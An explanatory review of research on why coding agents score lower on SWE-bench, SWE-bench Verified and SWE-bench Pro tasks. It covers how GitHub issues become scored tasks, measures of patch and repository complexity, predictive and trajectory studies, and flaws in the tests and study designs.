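# How repository complexity affects coding agents' success on real GitHub issues

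## How a GitHub issue becomes a scored task

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it submits a patch, a set of line changes to files. Researchers test agents mostly on old problems from GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code, each in its own repository. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue, and developers answer with a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review and merge if they accept it. Issues that developers have already resolved are convenient tests because researchers can give the agent the code as it stood before the fix, then run the developers' own tests to check whether the agent's patch works.

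Agents usually score lower when a fix spans many files, packages or repositories, when it has to pass a full build pipeline, or when it moves code to a new language version or framework. The competing explanations are the structure of the task, the reasoning it demands, and faults in the measurement. Judging between them requires knowing how scoring works.

### From issue to verdict

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out the method that later benchmarks have largely followed. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They split each pull request into a test patch, containing changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a reference patch, containing the rest. The reference patch is the developers' own fix, which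 papers usually call the gold patch. They then ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

One of these tasks comes from matplotlib, a plotting library. A user reported that the function `subplots` accepted `True` and `False` for two of its arguments but raised an error for 1 and 0, which the user expected to work the same way. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, a 2023 model, the issue text and the one file the developers had edited, and it wrote a patch in one attempt. (An agent today gets the whole repository and has to find that file itself.) Claude 2 widened two conditions to accept 1 and 0 as well. The developers' tidier fix treats anything that is not a string as true or false, and it also removed an old warning about integers.

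To score the patch, the evaluators reset the repository to its state before the fix, install it, add the developers' test files, apply the model's patch and run those test files. These tests are hidden from the model and fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they show whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the developers' fix, so they show whether the patch has broken anything else. The matplotlib task has one fail-to-pass test and 39 pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch passed all 40, so the task counts as resolved even though the patch differs from the developers' fix. If any test had failed or been missing from the log, the task would have counted as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which a patch passes every hidden test, normally on one attempt.

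The details of a run vary by evaluator. The research group Epoch AI describes its current procedure on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI places the agent in a container, an isolated Linux environment with the project's dependencies installed. It cuts off the network and deletes all version history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human fix. It also leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines.

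A published score also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a rise in Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2% when its developer used a custom scaffold. SWE-bench's maintainers now default to a ranking in which every model runs in the same small scaffold.

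### A patch that fixes the bug and still fails

The rule that every test must pass has consequences that an invented example makes plain. Suppose a web shop has a function that turns a written price into a number:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", "."))
```

The function turns commas into decimal points because the shop's first customers wrote prices as 3,50. An American user now opens an issue: `parse_price("1,200")` returns 1.2 and should return 1200. The agent finds the function and changes one line, so that the code deletes commas:

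```python
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The user's example now works. Of the four hidden tests, the fail-to-pass test checks that "1,200" gives 1200, and it passes. The other three are pass-to-pass tests, which check "7", "2.50" and "3,50". The first two pass, but the third fails because "3,50" now gives 350 instead of 3.5. The patch fixes the reported bug and passes three of the four tests, but it scores zero, the same as an empty patch.

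Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved". Of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that they could apply to the code, 110 resolved the issue without breaking any old tests, and another 26 resolved it but broke at least one. A further 907 did not make any fail-to-pass test pass. About half of the 968 failed patches broke an old test, but nearly all of those had also not fully fixed the issue. Only the 26 failed purely because they broke an old test, which is a small share of the failures but about a quarter of the number of successes. When the researchers read some of the near misses, they found that the change often dealt with the immediate issue but overlooked other modules that relied on the changed code. When code in one file relies on code in another, the link is called a cross-file dependency.

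However, Brand and Denain point out that the check for broken code runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. If the test for "3,50" were in a separate file for invoices, which the developers had no reason to edit, the same faulty patch would count as resolved. The check is therefore more likely to catch damage near the fix than elsewhere in the repository. This is a problem for studying cross-file dependencies, because the scores may be too high in exactly those cases.

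### Three benchmarks

SWE-bench, the original set of 2,294 tasks, draws on 12 Python repositories. The median task has an issue of 140 words, a repository of almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, and a reference patch that changes about 15 lines in a single function. One fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests determine whether the task counts as solved.

Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the hidden test requires the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to each task, and dropped a task if any one of the three saw a serious fault in the issue text or the tests. This removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder, including as many as it could of those that reviewers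 judged would take a developer more than an hour. Only 45 of the 500 were in that group, while 196 were judged to take less than 15 minutes.

The result, SWE-bench Verified, is cleaner but narrower. Brand and Denain report that the web framework Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, that five repositories supply more than 80%, and that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. They attribute this to how the tasks were selected. A merged pull request that includes tests is more likely than most to concern a small, isolated bug, and reviewers who remove vague issues also remove some that a developer with more context could have solved. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fix changes only one or two lines in 161 of the 500 tasks.

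That figure was part of their case for a harder benchmark. SWE-bench Pro, which the company Scale AI released in September 2025, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. They fall into three sets:

- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories;
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which Scale AI keeps private so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set;
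- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that it bought from start-ups.

The open-source repositories have licences that make companies wary of training on them. This is meant to limit contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data.

Deng and colleagues left out any fix of ten lines or fewer. They also rewrote the task descriptions, because tests are more likely to reject a correct solution when the change is larger. Each task has a problem statement in the style of an issue, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on particular names, a description of the interface. An agent on Pro therefore works from something closer to a specification than to the usual GitHub issue. In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a source of book data to Open Library, an online catalogue. One requirement is that the program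 skip a book if Google returns more than one match. The interface section names the new functions and the file in which the tests expect to find them. Without the requirements and interface descriptions, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a record score of 80.9% on Verified as of February 2026. It also announced that the company would stop reporting Verified scores after an audit found faulty tests and contamination. On Pro, the highest scores in the 2025 paper were 43.6% on the public set, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 17.8% on the commercial set, by Claude Opus 4.1. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figures for both benchmarks are out of date and don't show the limit of what agents can do now.

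### What "complexity" can mean

People may call a task complex because of the size of the edit, the size and layout of the repository, the dependencies between files, or the tooling around the code. A task can be complex in one of these ways and simple in another, such as a one-line fix in a repository of a million lines.

The edit is the easiest of these to count. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a Tencent team that includes none of the Pro paper's authors, measures the reference patches of several benchmarks by a single rule. It counts every file in the patch except test files, and adds together the lines inserted and deleted. The table gives its averages per task beside the figures that the benchmarks' builders published.

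| Benchmark | Tasks counted | Files | Lines added | Lines removed | Lines in total | Builders' own figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 1.66 | 26.7 | 11.0 | 37.7 | 1.7 files, 32.8 lines |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.25 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 14.3 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (public set) | 731 | 5.07 | 120.3 | 49.2 | 169.5 | 4.1 files, 107.4 lines |

The two counts for Pro are far apart, and neither paper explains why. The difference probably comes from the counting rule, which the Pro paper does not give, rather than the choice of tasks, since both sets of statistics describe the public set. The Pro paper's count may exclude deleted lines, but that would not fully explain the gap, because the added lines alone come to 120.3, which is still more than 107.4. Another guess is that it leaves out documentation and configuration files, which would lower both the file count and the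 line count. Even for the original SWE-bench, where both counts add insertions to deletions and exclude tests, the totals differ by about 15%. The Tencent figures are better for comparing benchmarks because every row uses the same counting rule. By that rule, an average Pro patch changes about four times as many files and twelve times as many lines as an average Verified patch.

Averages also overstate the size of a typical task. In SWE-bench, the mean patch is about twice as long as the median because a few patches are very large (the largest changes 5,888 lines). Line and file counts don't measure how scattered an edit is. Ten changed lines in a file may form one continuous block, called a hunk, or ten separate hunks.

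Any study that sorts tasks by the size of the reference patch may also overstate how large a change a task requires, because the patch records the fix the developers chose, and a smaller one may exist. In a task from `requests`, a Python library for fetching web pages, users who mistyped a proxy address got a misleading error message. The developers' fix took 11 lines across two files, defining a new type of error in one and using it in the other. Such a study would classify this as a two-file task, although Claude 2 solved it with six lines in one file.

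Even the easy benchmarks use large repositories. The average SWE-bench repository has 438,000 lines of code outside its tests, though `requests` has only about 30,000 and the astronomy library astropy has about 804,000. Layout also varies, and a repository with many packages may be harder to search than you would expect from its line count.

Dependencies between files are harder to measure because much of the work they cause does not appear in the patch. Deng and colleagues at Tencent distinguish context scope (how much code a person must understand to do the task) from change scope (how much they must modify). The price example has a small change scope, but its context scope includes every part of the shop that passes a price to the function. Ordinary benchmark tasks often contain such dependencies, but the table above cannot show them.

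Ordinary tasks involve almost no work on a project's build system, package dependencies or continuous integration (CI), the automatic pipeline that builds, checks and tests every proposed change. The benchmark's builders install the dependencies in advance, and the scoring runs chosen test files instead of the project's own pipeline. The Tencent team had a language model label the subject matter of each task, which gives a rough idea of what is missing. Build systems and package management came up in 0.2% of Verified tasks (one in 500) and 2.3% of Pro tasks. Work on compatibility or migration to another technology came up in 3.2% of Verified tasks and 9.6% of Pro tasks. No task in either benchmark had setting up an environment or a deployment as its aim.

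## The view that scattered edits and large repositories defeat agents

One explanation for the lower scores is that agents struggle when a fix is scattered across the code or the repository is large. An agent that has to change six places can miss any of them, and one miss usually means failure because the patch must pass every hidden test. A larger repository also contains more wrong files for the agent to open before it finds the right one. If these are the main problems, the scatter of the fix and the size of the repository should predict whether the agent succeeds.

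Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tested this view on a large scale. They took the idea from research on human developers, which had found that how widely a change was scattered across files and hunks was a more consistent sign of new defects than its length. Their results are the strongest evidence for the view, but they show less about causes than they appear to.

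### Predicting success from the shape of a task

The data came from *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a public collection of recorded agent runs from the cloud-computing company Together AI. The company had the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt each task several times in the OpenHands scaffold, with up to 100 steps per run. Al-Haque and Johnson left out tasks whose patches were in an incompatible format or whose repositories they could not match on GitHub. That left 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, averaging 4.8 runs per task. The agent succeeded in every run on 49.8% of the tasks, in no run on 32.5%, and in only some runs on 17.7%.

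The researchers then described each task with 54 numbers, or features:

- 13 describe the reference patch, such as the lines added and deleted, the number of hunks and the average distance between them;
- 14 describe the repository, such as its size in bytes, its number of files and how deeply its directories are nested;
- 27 describe the wording of the prompt, such as its length, its sentence structure and its use of ambiguous pronouns.

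They trained several statistical models on 36,615 of the tasks and tested them on the other 9,154. The main goal was to predict whether at least one run at a task would succeed, which was true of 67.5% of tasks.

They scored the predictors mainly by AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a predictor rates a random task that the agent solved at least once as more likely to be solved than a random task that it never solved. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

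| Features used | Number of features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 0.863 |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| Patch only | 13 | 0.846 |
| Repository only | 14 | 0.839 |
| Prompt only | 27 | 0.599 |

With all the features, the best predictor ranked a solved task above an unsolved one about 86% of the time. Predictors using only patch features or only repository features did almost as well, while one using only the prompt's wording did little better than guessing. Results were similar for predicting whether at least half of the runs would succeed. The exact share of successful runs was harder to predict, and the features explained about 41% of its variation.

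### Which features carry the weight

Al-Haque and Johnson used SHAP values to find out which features the predictor relied on. SHAP splits the difference between the prediction for a particular task and the average prediction among the features. It measures each feature's contribution in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, because contributions add up on that scale.

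An invented example shows how SHAP divides a change in a prediction among features. Suppose a predictor uses only lines deleted and number of hunks, and both are high for a certain task. Lines deleted alone would lower the log-odds of success by 0.6, hunks alone by 0.8, and both together by 1.0. If lines deleted are added first, they account for 0.6 and hunks for the remaining 0.4. If hunks are added first, they account for 0.8 and lines deleted for 0.2. SHAP averages over the two orders, so lines deleted get 0.4 and hunks get 0.6. The total drop of 1.0 lowers the predicted chance of success from 67.5% to 43%.

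A feature's overall weight is the average size of its contributions over all the test tasks. The number of lines deleted had the largest weight, 0.406, followed by the number of hunks and the average distance between hunks. Together, these three made up 29% of the total weight. The number of top-level directories in the repository came fourth, at 0.153. Higher values of all four pushed the prediction towards failure. A contribution of 0.406 moves a prediction of 67.5% up to about 76% or down to about 58%.

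The ranking only partly supports the view. The number of lines deleted measures how much code changes rather than how scattered the changes are, and Al-Haque and Johnson class it as edit volume. None of the three leading features counts files. A fix with ten hunks in one file has the same hunk count as a fix with one hunk in each of ten files.

The two extreme cases in the test set show how the contributions combine. The task with the highest predicted success, 0.997, comes from pygments, a library that colours source code according to its syntax. The patch is a compact edit in two places, and every structural feature raises the prediction. The agent solved this task. The task with the lowest predicted success, 0.013, comes from nikola, a program that builds websites, and the agent never solved it. The patch is only moderately large, but the repository's many top-level directories make the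 second-largest contribution to the low prediction. Al-Haque and Johnson take this case as a sign that a moderately scattered edit in a wide repository is enough to bring predicted success close to zero.

### When the wording matters

The highest-ranked prompt feature is 16th in the overall list, but prompt features are more prominent in tasks of middling difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson selected 575 test tasks whose predicted chance of success was within 0.05 of the average. A prompt feature was among the five largest contributors in 70.3% of these tasks, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tenth of tasks and 6.8% of the hardest tenth. In one task from sqlglot, a library that parses database queries, the density of prepositional phrases was the second-largest contributor.

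This finding partly reflects how the group was chosen. A task gets a middling prediction when its structural contributions are small or cancel each other out. When they are small, wording ranks higher even if its own contribution is no larger than usual. The largest contribution from wording was still typically about 40% of the size of the largest structural one. The comparison also measures how much the predictor used wording in these tasks, not whether wording made its predictions more accurate.

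The low score for prompts probably also reflects the choice of features, which measure grammar rather than content. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicted the results of many agents on four benchmarks, using a language model to grade each task on points such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. On SWE-bench Verified, a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate had an AUC of 0.718. Adding grades from the issue text alone raised this to 0.786, and grading with the repository, the tests and the reference patch as well raised it to 0.845. On SWE-bench Pro the three figures were 0.656, 0.718 and 0.750. The issue text supplied more than half of the improvement on both benchmarks, so it can reveal a good deal about how hard a task is, despite Al-Haque and Johnson's result.

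### Most of the bugs are artificial

About four-fifths of the tasks in the study are artificial bugs from SWE-smith rather than real GitHub issues. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created *SWE-smith* as training data. They took working Python projects, broke them in various ways and kept each change that made at least one test fail. A language model then wrote an issue describing the problem. The remaining tasks come from SWE-rebench, which collects real GitHub issues.

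The size of an edit in SWE-smith depends heavily on how its makers created the bug. Yang and colleagues also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1,000 tasks of each type except the merged bugs:

| How the bug was made | Tasks | Median lines edited | Solved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites a function from its description | 4,173 | 24 | 507 |
| A language model undoes an old pull request | 2,344 | 14 | 557 |
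| A program alters the code by a fixed rule | 15,641 | 5 | 745 |
| A language model plants a bug in a function | 17,887 | 3 | 802 or 605 (the paper gives both) |
| Several existing bugs are merged into one task | 10,092 | 11 | – |

Bug types with longer edits generally had lower success rates, consistent with the structural view. But the types also differ in ways other than edit length. Yang and colleagues found that most of the planted bugs were simple mistakes in assigning variables, such as two swapped values, which are easy to spot. When a model has rewritten a whole function, the agent may have to work out everything the original did. A long edit may therefore predict failure because it indicates the type of bug.

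The merged bugs are a particular problem for claims about scatter, because a merged task with four hunks may contain four unrelated bugs, whereas a real fix with four hunks is usually one change that affects four places. If an agent can fix each bug 80% of the time, it will fix all four only 41% of the time, even if scatter makes none of them harder. The issue text may also describe some of the bugs poorly, because the language model builds its example around a single failing test.

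It is also unclear what the top feature, "lines deleted", measures. The patch stored with each SWE-smith task is the change that caused the bug, and the fix is that change in reverse. Al-Haque and Johnson do not say whether they reversed the patches. If they did not, "lines deleted" in most of their tasks counts lines that the bug removed and the agent has to write again. This could change the result considerably, because Yang and colleagues made more than 6,000 of the tasks by deleting loops, conditions, assignments and similar code. Restoring missing code is plausibly harder than correcting a wrong line, but that would be a finding about missing code rather than scattered edits.

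Al-Haque and Johnson do not report separate results for the two sources or for the types of artificial bug. The source alone probably matters little. Together AI gives single-attempt success rates of 58.8% for SWE-smith and 57.5% for SWE-rebench. With four attempts at each SWE-smith task and eight at each SWE-rebench task, the share solved at least once rose to 64.9% and 73.9%. Predicting success from the source alone would give an AUC of about 0.53 on those figures, far below 0.863, though the type of bug could account for much more.

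Yang and colleagues themselves say that SWE-smith tasks are unsuitable for evaluation in their present form, partly because the agent can see and run the failing tests. Its mix of bugs is also unusual. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that bugs agents introduced by accident while adding features had a more natural mix of types than bugs they planted on purpose. SWE-smith also leaves out pull requests that changed more than eight files, so it has few of the very wide changes most relevant to the structural view.

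### The predictor may recognise the repository

The evidence about repositories has a more serious weakness. SWE-smith takes its tasks from only 124 repositories, with an average of 300 tasks from each, and uses a single version of each repository. Repository features such as the number of files and top-level directories are therefore almost identical for every task from the same repository, and together they identify which repository a task came from.

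Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task and do not report keeping each repository's tasks together in either the training or the test data. Of 300 tasks from one project, about 240 would have gone into the training data and 60 into the test data. The predictor could have learned how often the agent succeeds in nikola and applied that rate to the nikola test tasks, without learning anything general about large repositories. SWE-smith's list includes nikola, pygments and the projects behind the four middling tasks that Al-Haque and Johnson use as illustrations.

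If a repository had 30 top-level directories and a test that often failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's patch, the agent would fail most tasks there, however well it understood the code. The predictor would learn to associate 30 top-level directories with failure. Its predictions for other tasks from that repository would usually be right, even though merging the directories would not help the agent.

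The high repository-only score makes this concern more pressing. Repository features barely vary within a project, so an AUC of 0.839 means that success rates must differ widely between projects. The AUC would be about the same if the agent solved 97% of tasks in one group of repositories and 38% in another group with the same number of tasks. Repository size may explain some of that gap, but so may faulty test environments or the model's familiarity with particular projects. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that familiarity may play a role, since Qwen3-Coder was trained on public code.

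Their simplest predictor, which adds up the features with fixed weights, had an AUC of only 0.750, which is another warning sign. They conclude that the features affect success non-linearly. This may be true, but their better predictors use decision trees, which can also pick out individual repositories much more easily than a weighted sum can.

Studies that kept related data together show how much this can matter. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes an attempt to predict when lines of code will disappear. The score, on the same scale as an AUC, was 0.83 when the data was split by file, about 0.75 when it was split by commit, and lowest when whole repositories were held out. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.481, no better than guessing, for predictions of agent success in repositories missing from the training data.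 That test had only 12 repositories, and its 94% success rate left few failures to learn from. It is therefore weak evidence that such predictions are impossible.

Ge and colleagues give a better idea of how much accuracy a predictor might keep on unfamiliar tasks. When they held out all of SWE-bench Pro, their best AUC was 0.696, compared with 0.763 when the predictor had trained on other Pro tasks. The baseline for an unseen benchmark was 0.571, so some of what the predictor had learned about difficulty carried over. Al-Haque and Johnson's predictor would probably also keep some of its accuracy on new repositories, but we can't tell how much from the published results.

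The check is not difficult. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), a study of pull requests written by agents, includes a test in which no repository appears in both the training and the test data, for this reason. Reporting an average over repositories would also help. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a general guide, notes that a score pooled over all records gives more weight to groups with more records. Al-Haque and Johnson's headline figure of 1,553 repositories therefore suggests more variety than there is, because the score mostly reflects about 124 of them.

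This problem affects the patch features less, since they vary from task to task within a project. Adding the repository features to them raised the AUC by only 0.015. Ge and colleagues also found that once their predictor had the issue, the tests and the patch, information about the repository added only 0.005 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.018 on Pro. The evidence that scattered or lengthy edits defeat agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that large repositories do.

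### From prediction to cause

Work on other agents supports the scattered-edits part of this view. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) covers 372 bugs whose fixes have more than one hunk. Five leading language models from different families together fixed 116 of them, and did better when the hunks were similar and close together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the test with four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and again finds that differences between the hunks strongly predict failure. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to Qwen3-Coder or to artificial bugs.

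The usual explanation, that agents struggle to search large repositories, cannot fully account for their failures if they often fail after finding the right code. In a bug from Jackson Databind, a Java library, three of the four agents found the right place to edit, but none produced a working fix. Having the edits close together did not guarantee success either. Some tasks with small reference patches have also remained unsolved by every agent that tried them.

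Al-Haque and Johnson list other limits on their findings. They studied a single model in a single scaffold, and an agent that searches for files differently might cope better with a wide repository. Nearly all the code is Python. The patch features come from the developers' fix, although the agent may choose a simpler one. Because the predictions depend on that fix, a benchmark designer who already has it can estimate how hard a task will be before paying for any runs, but a developer with an open issue can't, since they don't yet know how many lines the fix will delete or how many hunks it will have.

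SHAP values describe how the predictor reaches its answer, so they cannot establish what causes difficulty. If the number of hunks is a stand-in for the type of bug, SHAP will still attribute the prediction to the number of hunks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether features of the patch, tests and repository create difficulty or merely indicate it. They suggest building versions of a task that differ in only one respect, an approach that other researchers have since applied to messy code.

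SWE-smith's merged bugs would suit such an experiment. Researchers could run an agent on each bug alone and then on all of them together. If success on the merged task was about what the separate success rates implied, the extra hunks would only be extra chances to fail. If it was clearly lower, handling several edits at once would be a difficulty in its own right. This result would apply only to unrelated bugs. To study cross-file dependencies, researchers would need pairs of tasks that require the same change in behaviour, with the affected code in one place in one version and spread over several files in the other.

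## The view that reasoning about design is the harder part

The hardest part of fixing an issue may be understanding how the program fits together and deciding which part of it should change. A large comparison of agents included bugs that no agent fixed, even though each needed only a few changed lines in one file. Agents should have little trouble with such bugs if scattered edits are the main obstacle. An agent may find the right file and understand the symptom but still put its fix in the wrong place.

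Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, make the strongest case for this explanation. They collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, which combined 14 models with eight scaffolds, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each trajectory records an agent's actions and the responses it received on one task. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 55 by none, and 416 by only some.

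### Twelve small fixes that no agent found

Of the 55 unsolved tasks, 12 have a reference patch with at most ten changes in a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these 12 with 25 tasks with equally small patches that every agent solved. The reference patches averaged 4.75 changes in the unsolved tasks and 3.76 in the solved ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Of the 90 task features the researchers tested, five differed significantly between solved and unsolved tasks, and none of the five described the patch. The clearest difference was in the number of fail-to-pass tests, which averaged 2.42 in the unsolved tasks and 1.24 in the solved ones. Code for reproducing the bug appeared in 67% of the unsolved issues and 24% of the solved ones, which is odd because such code normally helps developers.

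The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because both groups consist of tasks with small patches, which left little room for patch size to differ between them. With 90 features compared, four or five would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if the groups were alike. The difference in reproduction code could be due to chance, but the difference in fail-to-pass tests probably isn't, since chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Among patches of five changes or fewer, the differences in the tests were no longer significant, although only six of the unsolved tasks have patches that small.

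The better evidence comes from the trajectories of the best-performing agents, which Mehtiyev and Assunção compared with the reference patch for each of the 12 tasks. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to poor judgement about the program's design. Usually the agent changed code affected by the problem instead of the code that caused it. In one Django task, for example, the agent corrected a value where the program used it, while the developers corrected it where the program produced it. In the other two tasks, one agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it, and another used the wrong commands for TeX, a typesetting language.

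Mehtiyev and Assunção made these judgements in hindsight, using the developers' patch to decide where the fix belonged, and a failed patch will nearly always differ from that patch in some way. They did not make the same comparison for successful patches, so it is unclear how often agents put a fix in a different place and still pass.

### A figure that doubles its resolution

The researchers' main example is matplotlib-23476, a bug in the plotting library. Every matplotlib figure has a resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On a high-resolution screen, such as an M1 Mac's, matplotlib doubles the DPI for display and keeps the original value in a separate variable.

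The bug appeared when users saved a figure with pickle, Python's system for storing objects to reload later. Matplotlib saved the doubled DPI, then treated it as the original and doubled it again when the user reloaded the figure. A figure that began at 200 DPI went to 400, then 800, and kept doubling with each save and reload.

The developers' fix adds three lines to the method that prepares a figure for saving. In simplified form, the central step is:

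```python
state["_dpi"] = state["_original_dpi"]
```

This puts the original number back before matplotlib saves the figure, and the display code stays as it was.

The best agent spent 61 steps on the task. It found the file that contains this method and identified that the DPI was doubling, but it tried to prevent this by editing four files that handle display. Fixing the problem there is risky because the saved file may still contain the wrong number. If a patch stopped the doubling only on reload, a figure saved on the Mac at 400 DPI would still open at 400 instead of 200 on an ordinary screen.

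The example also complicates the structural view. The agent edited four files, while the developers needed only one, because it chose the wrong place to intervene. That misjudgement caused both the scattered edit and the failure, but researchers who counted the files in agents' own patches might conclude that the scatter caused the failure.

In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on a random sample of 100 Verified tasks, then examined 243 failures by hand. They found a similar pattern, with errors most common in choosing a strategy and working out its logic, and least common in finding the faulty code. The models often fixed only part of a problem or rewrote too much, and they tended to follow users' speculative suggestions about the cause. This is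 good evidence about small fixes but weaker evidence about changes across many packages, where finding all the relevant code may be much harder.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison of scaffolds, which provide the tools for searching and editing, offers some further support. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resolve rate from 33.6% to 53.0%, but Claude 4 Sonnet's only from 66.6% to 70.4%. Claude Opus 4.5's resolve rates on two scaffolds differed by less than a percentage point. The tools don't seem to be the main limit for recent models on these tasks, because if they were, a better scaffold should help a great deal. But a stronger model also searches better with the same tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning about design.

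### Why failed runs look longer

Earlier studies had found that agents' failed runs were longer than their successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same for each of the 19 agents they examined, with failed runs between 14% and 112% longer on average.

The result reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. Across the 416 tasks with mixed results, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks, or 63%.

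An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a careful agent and a hasty agent each attempt the same ten easy tasks and ten hard ones:

| Agent | Each easy task | Easy tasks solved | Each hard task | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 steps | 9 | 60 steps | 5 |
| Hasty | 20 steps | 7 | 50 steps | 2 |

The careful agent averages 41 steps in successful runs and 55 in failed ones, because most of its failures are on hard tasks, which take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. The hasty agent averages 27 and 42 for the same reason. On any single task, however, the careful agent takes ten more steps than the hasty one and is more likely to succeed. When only one of them solves a task, it is usually the careful agent, so the successful run is usually the longer one.

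Task difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the number of steps an agent takes and its chance of success. Comparing agents on the same task removes this confounder but introduces another, the agent's ability. The reversal therefore doesn't show that making an agent work longer would help it.

The same caution applies to the findings about how agents spend their steps. Agents that read more code before their first edit had higher resolve rates, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. Those that spent more of their steps on testing also did better, with a correlation of 0.50. These habits may help, or stronger models may be more likely to have them. One agent solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on testing. In the six agents the researchers examined more closely, the habits hardly changed with the size of the fix.

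### What the twelve tasks can prove

The evidence supports Mehtiyev and Assunção's statement that patch complexity *alone* does not explain failure, but their claim elsewhere that the 12 tasks "invalidate" earlier conclusions linking patch complexity to task difficulty is too strong. In their own data, the correlation between patch complexity and success is −0.38, so larger patches do tend to go with failure. A correlation of that size allows many exceptions, and 12 tasks out of 500 can't refute it. The 12 tasks are also consistent with Al-Haque and Johnson's prediction study, which found a strong tendency but not a perfect ranking.

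They also describe the 12 as tasks that human reviewers considered easy. The reviewers estimated that four would take a developer less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour. About 39% of all Verified tasks are in the quickest group, compared with a third of the 12, so the reviewers thought the 12 were about as hard as the rest of the benchmark.

A more serious problem is that some of the 12 tasks may be unfair. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to check Verified for tests that require details missing from the issue. Its two opening examples, django-16667 and django-13794, are among the 12.

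The task in django-16667 is to stop a form for entering dates from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the code to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that does not appear in the issue. An agent that returned the submitted values, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but still fail the test. Mehtiyev and Assunção list this task as a control-flow error.

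Researchers also disagree about django-13794, which involves Django's "lazy" strings, whose text is computed only when needed. The issue reports that the `add` template filter returns nothing when it joins an ordinary string to a lazy one. The developers fixed this by making lazy objects in general support addition, and one hidden test adds two lazy *integers*. A fix inside the filter solves the reported problem but fails that test. Mehtiyev and Assunção say that the agent treated the symptom instead of the root cause, while Aggarwal and Hu say that the test goes beyond the issue. Both descriptions fit, because the developers' fix is more general and an experienced maintainer might well prefer it, but nothing in the issue calls for it.

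In a third task, django-10999, the issue description is misleading. It concerns a function that reads lengths of time from text and mishandles some negative values. In *Fix parse_duration() for some negative durations*, the user heikkimattila suggested a change that would let the function accept minus signs after a colon. In the later discussion, Django's maintainers decided that such values were invalid and that a minus sign at the front should make the whole duration negative. SWE-bench gives agents the original description without the discussion, so an agent that follows the suggestion builds something the maintainers rejected. Mehtiyev and Assunção count this as a failure to redesign, but the agent lacked information the developers had.

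The other nine are not among the published examples of faulty tasks. OpenAI's audit found faults in most of the hard Verified tasks it examined, but it lists none of the 12. Some of the nine probably have similar problems, though. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests on flagged tasks of this kind, 545 of the 745 failed patches they regraded passed. Some of those 545 may still be wrong, because a looser test can also pass an incomplete fix.

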